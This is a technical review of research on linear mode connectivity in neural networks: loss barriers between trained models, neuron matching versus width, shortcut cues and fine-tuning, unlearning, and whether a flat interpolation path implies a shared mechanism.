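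The setting is also less like real classifiers than it may look, because fixing every output weight at the same positive value makes the network's output a convex function of its input. A convex function cannot rise and fall repeatedly, so the network could memorise examples of the complex attribute but could not learn its alternating rule.

### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

The main empirical support for the conjecture comes from fine-tuning experiments. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without cues, and measured the loss along the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. These comparisons are cleaner than the earlier ones because the two networks in each pair share all the training before fine-tuning, so their neurons are less likely to be in a different order.

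| First training | Fine-tuning rate | Line between the networks, on images with cues | Response to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in some images | Small or medium | Flat | Much as before fine-tuning |
| Cue in some images | Large | Barrier | Little or none |
| Cue in every image | Large, medium or small | Barrier | Changed |

In the last row, every training image had a cue, so the network learned nothing about the photographs and had no useful features for images without boxes. It had to learn new ones even at a small learning rate.

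In every case, barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together, as the conjecture predicts. But a larger learning rate also moves the weights further, and that alone could both raise a barrier and change the mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that barriers and mechanism are correlated, but not whether a barrier carries information beyond the distance the weights travelled.

Fine-tuning on clean data at an ordinary learning rate can leave a shortcut in place. Clean images contain no boxes, so a network can improve on them without becoming less reliant on the box. The workshop abstract *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* (Lubana et al., 2022) drew a stronger claim from the flat lines in the first row. It stated the converse of the conjecture, that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar.

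### Fine-tuning towards a barrier

If a barrier indicates a different mechanism, then training a network to put a barrier between itself and its earlier weights might make it give up a shortcut. Lubana and colleagues call this connectivity-based fine-tuning. Let θ be the current weights and θ_C the weights after training with cues. The method needs some images with cues and a smaller clean set without them, and it minimises the sum of three terms:

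- The clean term is the ordinary classification loss of θ on the clean images.
- The barrier term takes a random point on the straight line between θ and θ_C, most often near the middle, and measures the loss there on images with cues. The penalty is |1 − loss|, which pushes the loss on the line up towards 1 but gives no reward for going higher.
- The invariance term takes the average activations in the last hidden layer for each class, once on images with cues and once on clean images. The penalty is the squared distance between the two averages, averaged over the classes.

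To reduce the barrier term, the training program computes the gradient of the loss at the chosen point and multiplies it by 1 − t, the share of θ in that point's weights. It then updates θ and leaves θ_C fixed.

They tested the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on 47,500 images, using the remaining 2,500 as the clean set. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60 per cent of the original training images had a cue, averaged over three seeds. Last-layer retraining replaces the final layer and trains only the new one. The probing-first method does the same, then fine-tunes the whole network.

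| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Probing first | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network is 75.7 per cent accurate without a box but only 23.6 per cent accurate when the box points to a random class. It can classify the photographs, but it relies on the box when there is one. With the connectivity-based method, accuracy is 73.4 per cent when the box points to a random class and close to that when the box is correct or absent, so the box has almost no influence. The network also keeps most of what it learned about photographs in the first training,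 since a network trained from scratch on just the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5 per cent.

The results on CIFAR-100 are weaker, and the paper's claim that the new method makes networks completely invariant to cues doesn't hold there. With 60 per cent cue data, accuracy was 42.7 per cent without a cue and 65.0 per cent with a correct one, so the network was still using the cue. With 90 per cent cue data, the figures were 28.5 and 72.9 per cent.

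The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because its barrier and invariance terms use the images with cues during fine-tuning, while the other methods use only clean images. To use the new method, a developer would need to know which shortcut to remove and have examples both with and without it.

Lubana and colleagues removed the barrier and invariance terms one at a time to see which was responsible for the effect. The next table shows accuracy with a randomised cue, again for 60 per cent cue data.

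| Dataset | Fine-tuning, medium rate | All three terms | No barrier term | No invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.6% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.8% | 36.4% | 17.5% | 36.5% |
| Dominoes | 43.8% | 67.5% | 63.2% | 41.8% |

They conclude that a network cannot break its reliance on the cue without the barrier term. This fairly describes the CIFAR-100 results, but on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes most of the improvement remains without that term. Some reliance on the cue also remains, since the CIFAR-10 network without the barrier term was 93 per cent accurate with a correct cue and 75.8 per cent accurate without one.

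On Dominoes, removing the invariance term cancelled the improvement. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to go against the cue by choosing a label other than the one the clothing picture indicated. If so, correct cues should lower its accuracy more than random ones, but its accuracy was nearly the same with both, at 40.4 and 41.8 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent without any clothing picture. It seems more likely that clothing pictures of any kind disrupted the network's predictions. They also lowered the accuracy of the network trained from scratch on clean images, by the same amount whether they were correct or random.

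The method has another weakness as a test of the conjecture. The barrier term raises the loss on the line, not the amount by which that loss exceeds the loss at the endpoints, so a network can satisfy it partly by doing worse on images with cues. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network was only 71.5 per cent accurate on those images, so its loss there was probably far above that of the original network. Some of the high loss between the two would then be a steady rise from one endpoint to the other, which the formula does not count as a barrier. The method is good evidence that one can remove a known shortcut with few clean images, but weaker evidence that the barrier removes it.

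### Natural data and language models

The artificial cues make the experiments precise, but they also make the problem unusually easy to define, because each cue is simple, separate from the rest of the image and under the experimenter's control. Natural shortcuts can be harder to isolate, because changing a background may also change the lighting or the outline of the object. Lubana and colleagues propose using generative models to produce realistic counterfactual images, and cite the BERT clusters as independent support from text models.

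Later work applies these ideas to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers after unlearning. Accuracy on the examples the classifiers were meant to forget had dropped to around 50 per cent, but further training on only the other examples restored it to nearly 100 per cent. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50 per cent.

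Siddiqui and colleagues found two predictors of how well an unlearned model would resist this recovery: its distance from the original model and whether a straight low-loss line joined the two. This fits the fine-tuning results, where networks that stayed linearly connected to their earlier weights kept their old shortcut. It also leaves the same question open, because both measures predicted the outcome.

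In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) extended the approach to language models. They joined pairs of unlearned models by curves and tested 16 evenly spaced points on each. On one curve, for models meant to forget a set of news articles, the measures of forgetting and of retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, for which values near zero are best, varied between −100 and 100. Both models in each pair came from the same original, so these were not independent runs. Even so, the results show, as the cue experiments did, that models on a curve that looks flat by one measure can behave very differently by another.

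The curves were also smoother in larger models. When the models had to forget 1 per cent of the data, the forgetting measures rose by at most 18.1 points for a model with one billion weights and 7.5 points for one with eight billion. But Cheng and Amiri report that the smoother curves came with worse unlearning, so the smoothness does not show that the larger models had found a better solution.

Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines from unlearned models to a model retrained without the forgotten data. For most unlearning methods, the measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line, even when the two models were about equally useful. They infer that these methods reach their results by a different mechanism from retraining. This inference assumes Conjecture 1 and applies it to straight lines drawn without neuron matching. Testing the conjecture on language models would require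 an independent measure of mechanism, such as changing one attribute of the text at a time and comparing how the two models respond.

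## Whether a low barrier comes from shared solutions or from width

The zero barriers that *Git Re-Basin* reports were between very wide networks whose neurons had been matched. Most researchers credit the matching and think width helps it, since a wider layer has more possible neuron orders and is more likely to have a good one. But width alone might explain most of the effect. If averaging succeeds in very wide networks whatever order their neurons are in, a low barrier between two of them is poor evidence that they reached the same solution.

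### Averaging very wide networks without matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different seeds and averaged their weights without reordering the neurons. As the networks grew wider, the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily towards that of the endpoints. For the widest networks, the table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint in percentage points, as a mean and standard deviation over three merges.

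| Network | Images | Width multiplier | Drop without matching | Drop after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Shuffling the neurons of both networks at random before averaging also left the accuracy high. Weight matching made the drop larger in three of the four rows, but three merges with such large spreads can't show that matching does harm. According to an appendix to the paper, matching tends to lower the barrier at every width, but this doesn't fit the table. It is safer to conclude that these networks didn't need matching to stay accurate after averaging.

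The loss behaved differently from the accuracy and, without a correction, stayed well above the endpoints' loss because the averaged network chose the right classes with too little confidence. Ito and colleagues rescaled the output scores by a single constant, known as a temperature. They chose the constant using 20 per cent of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The loss barrier was then 0.066 for VGG-11 and 0.087 for ResNet-20. Rescaling changes the loss but not the accuracy, because the same class still scores highest. For the loss figures, as with REPAIR, there is therefore a question about whether a corrected network still counts as a point on the line.

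Width was also not enough by itself, and the result held only for some training recipes. When weight decay was 0.0001 instead of the 0.003 used in the main experiments, the averages of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, even with the same architectures. The paper is inconsistent here too, because an appendix reports that less weight decay gives smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks. Training with Sophia, an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss, left clear barriers in every case except the fully connected networks on MNIST, though the group didn't retune the other settings for it.

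### Two networks side by side in one set of weights

A variant of the two-neuron example shows how averaging can work without matching. Each network now has four neurons. Network A computes x with its first two neurons, as before, and all the weights of its last two are zero. Network B does the reverse. At the midpoint, every working neuron keeps half of its incoming weight and half of its outgoing weight, so it contributes a quarter of its former output. Each network's working pair therefore contributes x/4, for a total of x/2.

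The squared error at x = 1 or x = −1 is now 1/4, compared with 1 when the two networks used the same two neurons in opposite orders. Doubling the output of the new average gives exactly x, whereas no rescaling could correct the earlier average because it was zero for every input.

In a wide layer, this kind of separation can arise by chance. If two networks each rely on 20 neurons chosen at random out of 1,000, they share only 0.4 neurons on average.

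Ito and colleagues give a general version, which they call layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. Let zₐ and z_b be the features (the neurons' outputs) that networks a and b compute in layer ℓ − 1, and Wₐ and W_b their weights in layer ℓ. Suppose that the averaged network's features in layer ℓ − 1 are (1 − t)^(ℓ−1) zₐ + t^(ℓ−1) z_b. Its next layer multiplies them by (1 − t)Wₐ + tW_b, which gives

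(1 − t)^ℓ Wₐzₐ + t^ℓ W_b z_b + (1 − t)t^(ℓ−1) Wₐz_b + t(1 − t)^(ℓ−1) W_b zₐ.

The last two terms mix one network's weights with the other's features. They vanish if Wₐz_b and W_b zₐ are both zero, a condition called reciprocal orthogonality. A further condition, weak additivity, requires ReLU to give the same result whether it acts on the weighted sum of the two networks' signals or on each signal separately. This holds, for example, when different neurons are active in the two networks. If both conditions hold in every layer, and constant terms are negligible, layer ℓ of the averaged network outputs

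(1 − t)^ℓ × (features of a) + t^ℓ × (features of b).

The final layer then combines the two networks' scores, so the averaged network acts as an ensemble, a model that pools the outputs of several networks.

Take a three-layer network at the midpoint. For some image, a gives two classes the scores 4 and 0, and b gives them 2 and 1. The averaged network multiplies all four scores by (1/2)³ = 1/8 and adds them by class:

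- First class: (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75
- Second class: (0 + 1)/8 = 0.125

An ordinary ensemble that averages the scores would give 3 and 0.5. Both score the first class higher, but the ensemble assigns it a probability of 92 per cent and the averaged network only 65 per cent. If the first class is correct, the averaged network's loss is 0.43, while the mean loss of a and b is 0.17. The difference looks like a barrier of 0.26, but multiplying the averaged network's scores by 4 makes them equal to the ensemble's and lowers the loss to 0.08.

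The measurements broadly support this account. In wider networks, multiplying one network's weights by the other network's features gave a small result compared with multiplying them by its own features. Most neurons in the wide trained networks hardly responded to any input, and those that did overlapped less between the two networks as width increased. Ito and colleagues trace both effects to low rank, which means that a weight matrix responds to only a few independent directions of its input. Another network's features then fall mostly in directions the matrix does not respond to. Weight decay encourages low rank, and both conditions failed in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when weight decay was weak.

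The exponential shrinking appeared only in the fully connected networks. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20 the features kept their size, presumably because batch normalisation rescaled them, so the evidence for these two networks concerns only the direction of the features.

The barrier might be low simply because very wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. When Ito and colleagues moved a network in a random direction by the distance to the other trained network, its accuracy hardly changed once the network was moderately wide. They argue that this flatness can't fully explain the low barrier, because the averaged network would then keep its confidence and need no temperature correction. The random change also left the network's features much as they were, while the other trained network's features were clearly different.

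On this account, a low barrier requires only that each network have spare capacity for the other's features, so the two networks may have learned different ones.

### Feature mixing in matched and branched networks

Matched and branched networks seem to connect in a different way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked inside the averaged network and found that its features in nearly every layer point in the same direction as

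(1 − t) × (features of a) + t × (features of b).

This property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity. It held at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in fully connected networks and several image classifiers. It held for copies of a partly trained network and for independent networks after matching, but not for independent networks without matching. The features of a and b also differed noticeably, so the result doesn't come only from averaging two near-copies.

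If the property holds in the last layer and each endpoint has an error rate of at most ε, the error rate on the line is at most 2ε. This is because when both networks rank the correct class first, any weighted average of their scores does too, so the averaged network can be wrong only on images that at least one endpoint gets wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the property from two conditions. Weak additivity is one of them, as in the account of very wide networks. The other is commutativity:

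Wₐzₐ + W_b z_b = Wₐz_b + W_b zₐ.

The averaged layer computes

(1 − t)² Wₐzₐ + t² W_b z_b + t(1 − t)(Wₐz_b + W_b zₐ).

Commutativity lets us replace the last bracket with Wₐzₐ + W_b z_b, which simplifies the whole expression to (1 − t)Wₐzₐ + tW_b z_b. The coefficients no longer shrink with depth, so averaging the weights doesn't make the network's predictions less confident.

The condition rearranges to (Wₐ − W_b)(zₐ − z_b) = 0. The weights and features may both differ between the two networks, but multiplying the weight difference by the feature difference must give zero. Weight matching is meant to shrink the first factor and activation matching the second, which is how Zhou and colleagues explain why both methods work.

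The two accounts can both hold only in the degenerate case where the two networks' signals cancel on every input. Reciprocal orthogonality makes the right-hand side of the commutativity equation zero, so commutativity would require Wₐzₐ + W_b z_b to be zero too. Ito and colleagues found that in their unmatched wide networks, commutativity failed badly in every layer after the first, and that weight matching reduced the violation.

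Linear feature connectivity and its exponential version predict the same feature direction at the midpoint between networks a and b, where both have equal weight, so the direction there can't distinguish them. A quarter of the way from a to b (t = 1/4), linear feature connectivity gives b a 25 per cent share of the features in every layer, whereas the exponential version gives b a share of t³/[t³ + (1 − t)³] = 1/28, or less than 4 per cent, in the third layer. Zhou and colleagues measured features at the quarter points, but the corresponding measurements for unmatched wide networks cover only the midpoint.

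### What weight matching lines up

Ito and colleagues found that weight matching hardly brings two networks closer together. It reduced the distance between them by about 7 per cent for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and by 18 to 20 per cent for fully connected networks.

They also estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two endpoints, using a more general form of the ⅛ dᵀHd formula. For matched ResNet-20 networks, the estimate was 7.5, but the actual barrier was 0.17. For VGG-11, the figures were 3.0 and 0.035. The estimates would have been much more accurate if the matched networks were close enough for the loss to be roughly quadratic around them.

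Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in its input by producing one pattern u in its output, with a strength s. The strengths are called singular values and the patterns singular vectors. Reordering neurons rearranges the entries of u and v but leaves s unchanged, so matching cannot make two networks agree if their strengths differ. In ten networks that differed only in their seed, the strengths in the hidden layers were almost identical.

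The group reports that weight matching mainly aligns the strongest patterns. These patterns influence a layer's output most, so aligning them can preserve a network's function even when the many weak patterns, which make up much of the distance between the networks, remain unaligned. Activation matching works the same way.

This is better evidence for a shared solution than the barrier alone because it identifies something matched networks have in common. But it supports only a partial overlap, since the alignment covers only the strongest patterns, and two runs can have the same list of strengths without using the same patterns. Matching trained directly on the interpolation loss also lowers the barrier, but it doesn't align these patterns and does worse when merging three or more networks. A low barrier between two networks may therefore come from a search that fits that pair.

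### What the theory of wide networks proves

The strongest theoretical argument for a shared solution applies to networks with one hidden layer. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues, 2024) studies the mean-field regime, in which the network's output is the average of the contributions of very many neurons and training takes very small steps. Each neuron then changes almost independently of the others. The training recipe in effect determines a probability distribution over neurons, and the neurons in each run are a large sample from it.

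Two large samples from the same distribution look much alike, so nearly every neuron in one network has a similar neuron in the other, and reordering can line up these pairs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for two sufficiently wide networks trained independently for the same length of time, a suitable order exists with high probability. With that order, the averaged network's output at every point on the line is within any chosen margin of the average of the two outputs. The theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which rules out ReLU, although they say a weaker assumption would be enough.

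For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues must assume that the neurons in each layer are independent. This is true of random starting weights, but they leave open whether it holds after training. Their basic result for random networks also requires enormous widths, because the width required of each layer grows exponentially with the width of the layer before. If the base of the exponential were 10 and the input had five numbers, the first hidden layer would need about 100,000 neurons and the second about 10 to the power of 100,000. They acknowledge that this is excessive, and obtain more realistic widths by assuming that the neurons' weights vary mainly in a few directions, as they might when a task needs only a few features.

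Zhan and colleagues' 1/√m rate for one hidden layer also describes the barrier after matching. These theorems show that wide networks have an order of neurons that gives a low barrier. They don't show that other orders leave a high barrier, so they don't rule out that averaging works without matching. Ito and colleagues know of no theorem showing that width alone is enough for connectivity.

### Networks whose neurons have fixed roles

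Another way to test the role of neuron order is to prevent neurons from being reordered. If order causes the barriers between ordinary networks, giving every neuron a fixed role should remove them without matching. Lim and colleagues tried this in 2024 with W-asymmetric networks. They fixed some of each neuron's weights at random values, used the same values in every run, and trained only the rest. They fixed a different set of weights for each neuron, so swapping two neurons changes the function that the network computes.

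Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, found that breaking the symmetry in this way isn't enough. When they set the fixed weights to zero, the barriers between fully connected networks on MNIST remained high. With large fixed weights, the networks connected without matching. Large fixed weights also helped residual networks on CIFAR-10, but only partly.

Their explanation is that neurons with different fixed weights can still be interchangeable on real data. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a neuron's trainable weights must be for it to compute a given feature. Training tends to favour small weights, so if swapping two neurons' roles would require much larger weights, separate runs should assign the roles the same way. They call this neuron identifiability.

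When the fixed weights are large compared with the trained ones, swapping the roles of neurons i and j raises the sum of squared trainable weights by approximately

2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / μ.

Here vᵢ is the part of neuron i's fixed weights that acts along directions in which the data vary, and μ is the share of weights left trainable. If the data vary in only k directions, all the vectors vᵢ lie in a k-dimensional space. With few directions and many neurons, some of these vectors must be close together, and swapping the corresponding neurons has almost no effect. According to the theory, the smallest gap between the vectors for m neurons is on the order of √k · m^(−2/k) times the scale of the fixed weights.

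Bürgin and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights. The table compares the gap size calculated from the formula, without its constants, with the drop in training accuracy at the midpoint over two pairs of networks.

| Directions in the data (k) | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Drop at the midpoint, without matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
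| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

These results are good evidence against the view that connectivity comes only from extra width, because the barrier fell as neurons became easier to tell apart while the width stayed the same. In W-asymmetric networks with zero fixed weights, separate runs could still assign roles to neurons differently, and matching lowered the barrier about as well as in ordinary networks. This also suggests that differences in neuron order cause the barrier.

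However, the large fixed weights make the low barrier harder to interpret. Both runs share these weights, so the two networks become more alike by construction as the weights grow. A theorem in the paper shows that a layer's output along the line approaches a straight line between the endpoints' outputs as the trained weights shrink relative to the fixed ones. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that strong fixed weights limit which features a network can learn. The barrier may therefore be low partly because the two runs had little freedom to differ, rather than because ordinary training found the same solution twice.

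### Small gains near the endpoints

If matched networks share useful structure, moving one slightly towards the other might improve it. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found such an improvement. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, formed 50 pairs and matched the networks in each pair by their weights. They then moved each network a short distance towards its partner, choosing the distance on the training images, and measured its accuracy on the test images.

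The experiment took two matched networks at 16 times the standard width and moved each a tenth of the way toward the other. Two controls moved each network the same distance in a different direction. One direction was random, and the other reversed about half of the differences between the two networks' weights.

| Direction of the move | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards the matched network | +0.18 points |
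| Towards the unmatched network | −0.07 points |
| In a random direction | 0.00 points |
| With half of the differences reversed | −0.08 points |

The gain is tiny, about 18 of the 10,000 test images, but it recurs across many pairs. For matched pairs, it grew from 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the standard width to 0.18 at 16 times. On CIFAR-100 at the largest width, it was 0.32 points with matching and −0.01 without. The controls make it unlikely that just any small change to the weights would produce the same gain.

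Side-by-side networks wouldn't produce this gain. By the exponential formula, a tenth of the way along the line, the other network contributes only about 0.1 per cent of the output in a three-layer network, and far less in a deeper one. The moved network should therefore make almost the same predictions as before. Shared features are a reasonable candidate for explaining the result for matched pairs instead.

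The evidence is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. Kiss and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001, the value at which Ito and colleagues found large barriers between unmatched networks. The unmatched pairs were therefore probably not connected, so the experiment doesn't compare two kinds of low-barrier path. It shows that matching matters under this training recipe, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* doesn't dispute.

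The effect also did not distinguish matched from unmatched pairs in Tiny-10, a small convolutional network without residual connections. With the move fixed in advance, the gains at 8 times the standard width were 0.04 points with matching and 0.08 without. At 16 times, both were about 0.05. Matched pairs gained more only when Kiss and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point on the line, which favours lucky results.

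A network also doesn't seem to pick up knowledge specific to its partner. In the widest ResNet-20 networks, about 60 images went from wrong to right after the move. On average, the partner had labelled 40.7 of them correctly, and an unrelated third network had labelled 39.3 correctly. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner's direction acts as an informed kind of regularisation, a constraint that helps a network generalise. If so, the gain comes from something many trained networks share, though these results don't identify what it is.

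### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The studies disagree partly because they trained their networks differently. Zhou and colleagues also widened ResNet-20 by 32 times for their matching experiments, following the settings of *Git Re-Basin*, and describe their networks as unconnected before matching. Ito and colleagues used the same width with strong weight decay and found small barriers without matching. A fair comparison would require training one set of networks at several widths and strengths of weight decay, then testing every pair unmatched, randomly reordered and matched, with the same corrections for batch normalisation and temperature each time. It would also need many more than three pairs.

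Measuring features away from the midpoint would take little compute and be more decisive. A quarter of the way along the line, the other network's share of the features in a deep layer should be close to 25 per cent if the networks are combining their features as matched ones do, and close to zero if the features exist side by side.

Deleting neurons from the averaged network would test the same difference more directly. In a side-by-side average, removing the neurons that were active in network a should leave most of network b's function intact. In a matched average, the same neurons serve both networks, so removing them should damage both functions. Measurements by Ito and colleagues suggest the test is feasible, since active neurons overlapped little in unmatched wide networks and mostly coincided after matching.

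The best test would use pairs of networks known to have learned different things, such as the classifiers that Lubana and colleagues trained with and without the coloured box. If a low barrier requires only that the two networks' weights don't interfere, then averaging the weights of very wide versions trained with strong weight decay should give a network that does well on images with a correct box, even without matching neurons first. If a low barrier requires common features, a barrier should remain at any width.

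## What a flat line or a barrier tells us about mechanism

Researchers who agree on what produces a low barrier can still disagree about what it implies. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two models implies different mechanisms (Conjecture 1). In an earlier workshop abstract, they had instead inferred a shared mechanism from a flat line. The two claims are converses, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

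"A barrier implies different mechanisms" is logically equivalent to "the same mechanism implies no barrier". Neither lets us infer from a flat line whether the mechanisms are the same. The table shows which combinations each claim excludes after accounting for symmetry.

| | Flat line | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Fits both claims | Excluded by Conjecture 1 |
| Different mechanisms | Excluded by the converse | Fits both claims |

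In Lubana's fine-tuning experiments, every pair of networks either had a flat line and responded to the cue in much the same way, or had a barrier and responded differently. Those results fit both claims, so we can't use them to determine whether only one is true.

### A flat line between two different rules

Two models can use different mechanisms even when the training loss is flat along the line between them. For example, suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the target is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, either both 1 or both −1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first feature and (0, 1) only the second, but both models are right on every training example. So is every mixture (1 − t, t), because its weights add up to 1.

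Now make x₂ independent of x₁. The error of the mixture is

(1 − t)x₁ + t x₂ − x₁ = t(x₂ − x₁).

The difference x₂ − x₁ is 0 half the time and 2 or −2 otherwise, so its square averages 2 and the mean squared error is 2t².

| t | Weights | Training loss | Loss with x₂ independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 1.125 |
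| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

There is no barrier on the new data either, because the weighted average of the endpoint losses is 2t, and 2t² never exceeds it. The squared error of a linear model is a convex function of its weights, so no test data could produce a barrier between two such models. The difference in mechanism shows up only in the endpoint losses, which are 0 and 2.

Ordinary training can produce both models. Because x₁ equals x₂ in every training example, gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.4) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at (−0.4, 0.6) ends at (0, 1). All runs end in one convex basin, but the seed determines how much each model relies on x₂. If the starting weights are small, every run ends near (0.5, 0.5), so the models differ only slightly.

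The example also shows a weakness in Lubana's definition of mechanism, which depends only on whether a network is invariant to a change. The models (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both get worse when either feature is randomized, so they have the same mechanism by this definition. But when x₂ is randomized, their losses are 0.02 and 1.62. Comparing how much the loss rises is more informative than checking only whether it rises.

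Lubana and colleagues also define a stricter relation, mechanistic connectivity, which requires two networks to have low loss on every counterfactual dataset and to stay connected on each one. This would separate (1, 0) from (0, 1). Taken literally, it would also separate (0, 1) from an exact copy of itself, since neither has a low loss once x₂ is random. Requiring the two networks to have similar losses on each dataset, instead of low losses, would avoid this problem.

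### Attributes of similar complexity

Lubana and colleagues accept that a flat line can join networks with different mechanisms. They note that one can interpolate between any two exact solutions of a linear system, whatever features the solutions use. Their theorem rules out a flat line only when two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, so it does not cover attributes of the same complexity, such as x₁ and x₂ above.

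They describe this exception as possible in theory but "practically not feasible". Gradient descent tends towards solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin, and these solutions use all the equally simple attributes. A network trained on data with several such attributes would already have learned them all, so training on other data could not add a different mechanism.

The linear model partly supports this argument, since small starting weights lead to (0.5, 0.5), which uses both features. But two networks that have both learned a feature can still rely on different sets of features. Suppose a second model trains on data where only x₂ predicts the target, and ends at (0, 1). On the original data, the line between the two models is flat. If x₁ becomes random while the target stays equal to x₂, the loss of (0, 1) stays at 0 but the loss of (0.5, 0.5) rises to 0.5, so the models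 have different mechanisms even by Lubana's definition.

The experiments in the paper's appendix don't settle the question, because they use one attribute of complexity 0 and one of complexity 4 and never compare networks that rely on different attributes of equal complexity.

Equal complexity doesn't guarantee a flat line either. The appendix proposes a shortcut for predicting connectivity, which is to compare the share of neurons that are active in each network on each input. It states that if the shares are equal, some reordering must connect the networks. A small counterexample uses the appendix's own kind of network, with two neurons and fixed output weights:

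f(x) = ½[ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x)].

Suppose the data are the point (0, 0), labelled 0, and the four corners (±1, ±1), labelled 1. Network A has the weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and computes |x₁|. Network B has the weights (0, 2) and (0, −2) and computes |x₂|. Both fit the data exactly. In each network, exactly one neuron is active at each corner and none is active at the centre, so the two networks have the same share of active neurons at every data point.

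With two neurons, there are only two orders to try. At the midpoint, the averaged network computes ½|x₁ + x₂| under one order and ½|x₁ − x₂| under the other. Both functions are 0 at two of the four corners, so the mean squared error over the five points is 0.4. The shares are equal because each network has one active neuron at each corner, but the networks divide the corners between their neurons differently. These weights did not come from training, so the example refutes the general statement but does not show how often trained networks behave this way.

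Lubana and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning can replace a shortcut with a better feature only if the two are similarly complex, because otherwise the network has to cross a loss barrier. If this is right, a flat line between the weights before and after fine-tuning is least informative when the shortcut and the intended feature are about equally easy to learn, since fine-tuning could then have changed the mechanism without creating a barrier.

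### Disagreement between two seeds with a nearly flat line

*Altair-Nidhogg* gives a practical example of a nearly flat line between models that make different decisions. Three researchers at Intel fine-tuned Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses between options, each with a name and a written description. They trained it twice with different seeds, starting from the same released weights and using the same 2,818 synthetic examples. They then tested eleven evenly spaced points on the line between the two fine-tuned models.

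Both endpoints were 92.6 per cent accurate on 743 English test items, and the worst point between them was 91.9 per cent accurate. The barrier of 0.7 percentage points is about five items, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 1.5 points. Picking the lowest of nine interior points tends to exaggerate a dip. The lowest point was also only a tenth of the way along the line, where we would expect a real barrier to be small. On a second pair of runs, trained with an altered recipe, the barrier was 0.1 points and its interval included zero. We can reasonably treat both lines as flat in accuracy, though the group didn't report the loss.

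The 8.3 per cent disagreement was measured on 1,065 decisions, including 322 multilingual items not included in the barrier measurement. The first model was only about 74 per cent accurate on those items, so some of the disagreement may come from them. Numerical noise is not the cause, because two separate constructions of the same averaged model gave identical decisions. The figure is weak evidence about mechanism because two models can disagree on borderline items without relying on different features.

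Another test in the same paper bears more directly on mechanism because it moves the options' names onto the wrong descriptions. A model should still choose correctly if it relies on the descriptions, but fail if it relies on the names. The first seed scored about 33 per cent, calculated from the paper's reported gains. Two further seeds of the same recipe scored 37.1 and 44.8 per cent, with intervals that do not overlap. All the seeds relied heavily on names, but not equally. Averages of two seeds were, if anything, slightly more accurate on ordinary items than the seeds themselves, so there was no general sign of a barrier at the midpoint.

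The group also trained a version of Laya on extra examples with rewritten names, which scored 82.3 per cent on the test with swapped names. Accuracy on ordinary English items showed no barrier on the line from the first seed to this version, even though the two endpoints differed by about 50 points in how well they handled swapped names. As in the two-weight regression, accuracy on ordinary items stayed flat despite a large change in what the model relies on.

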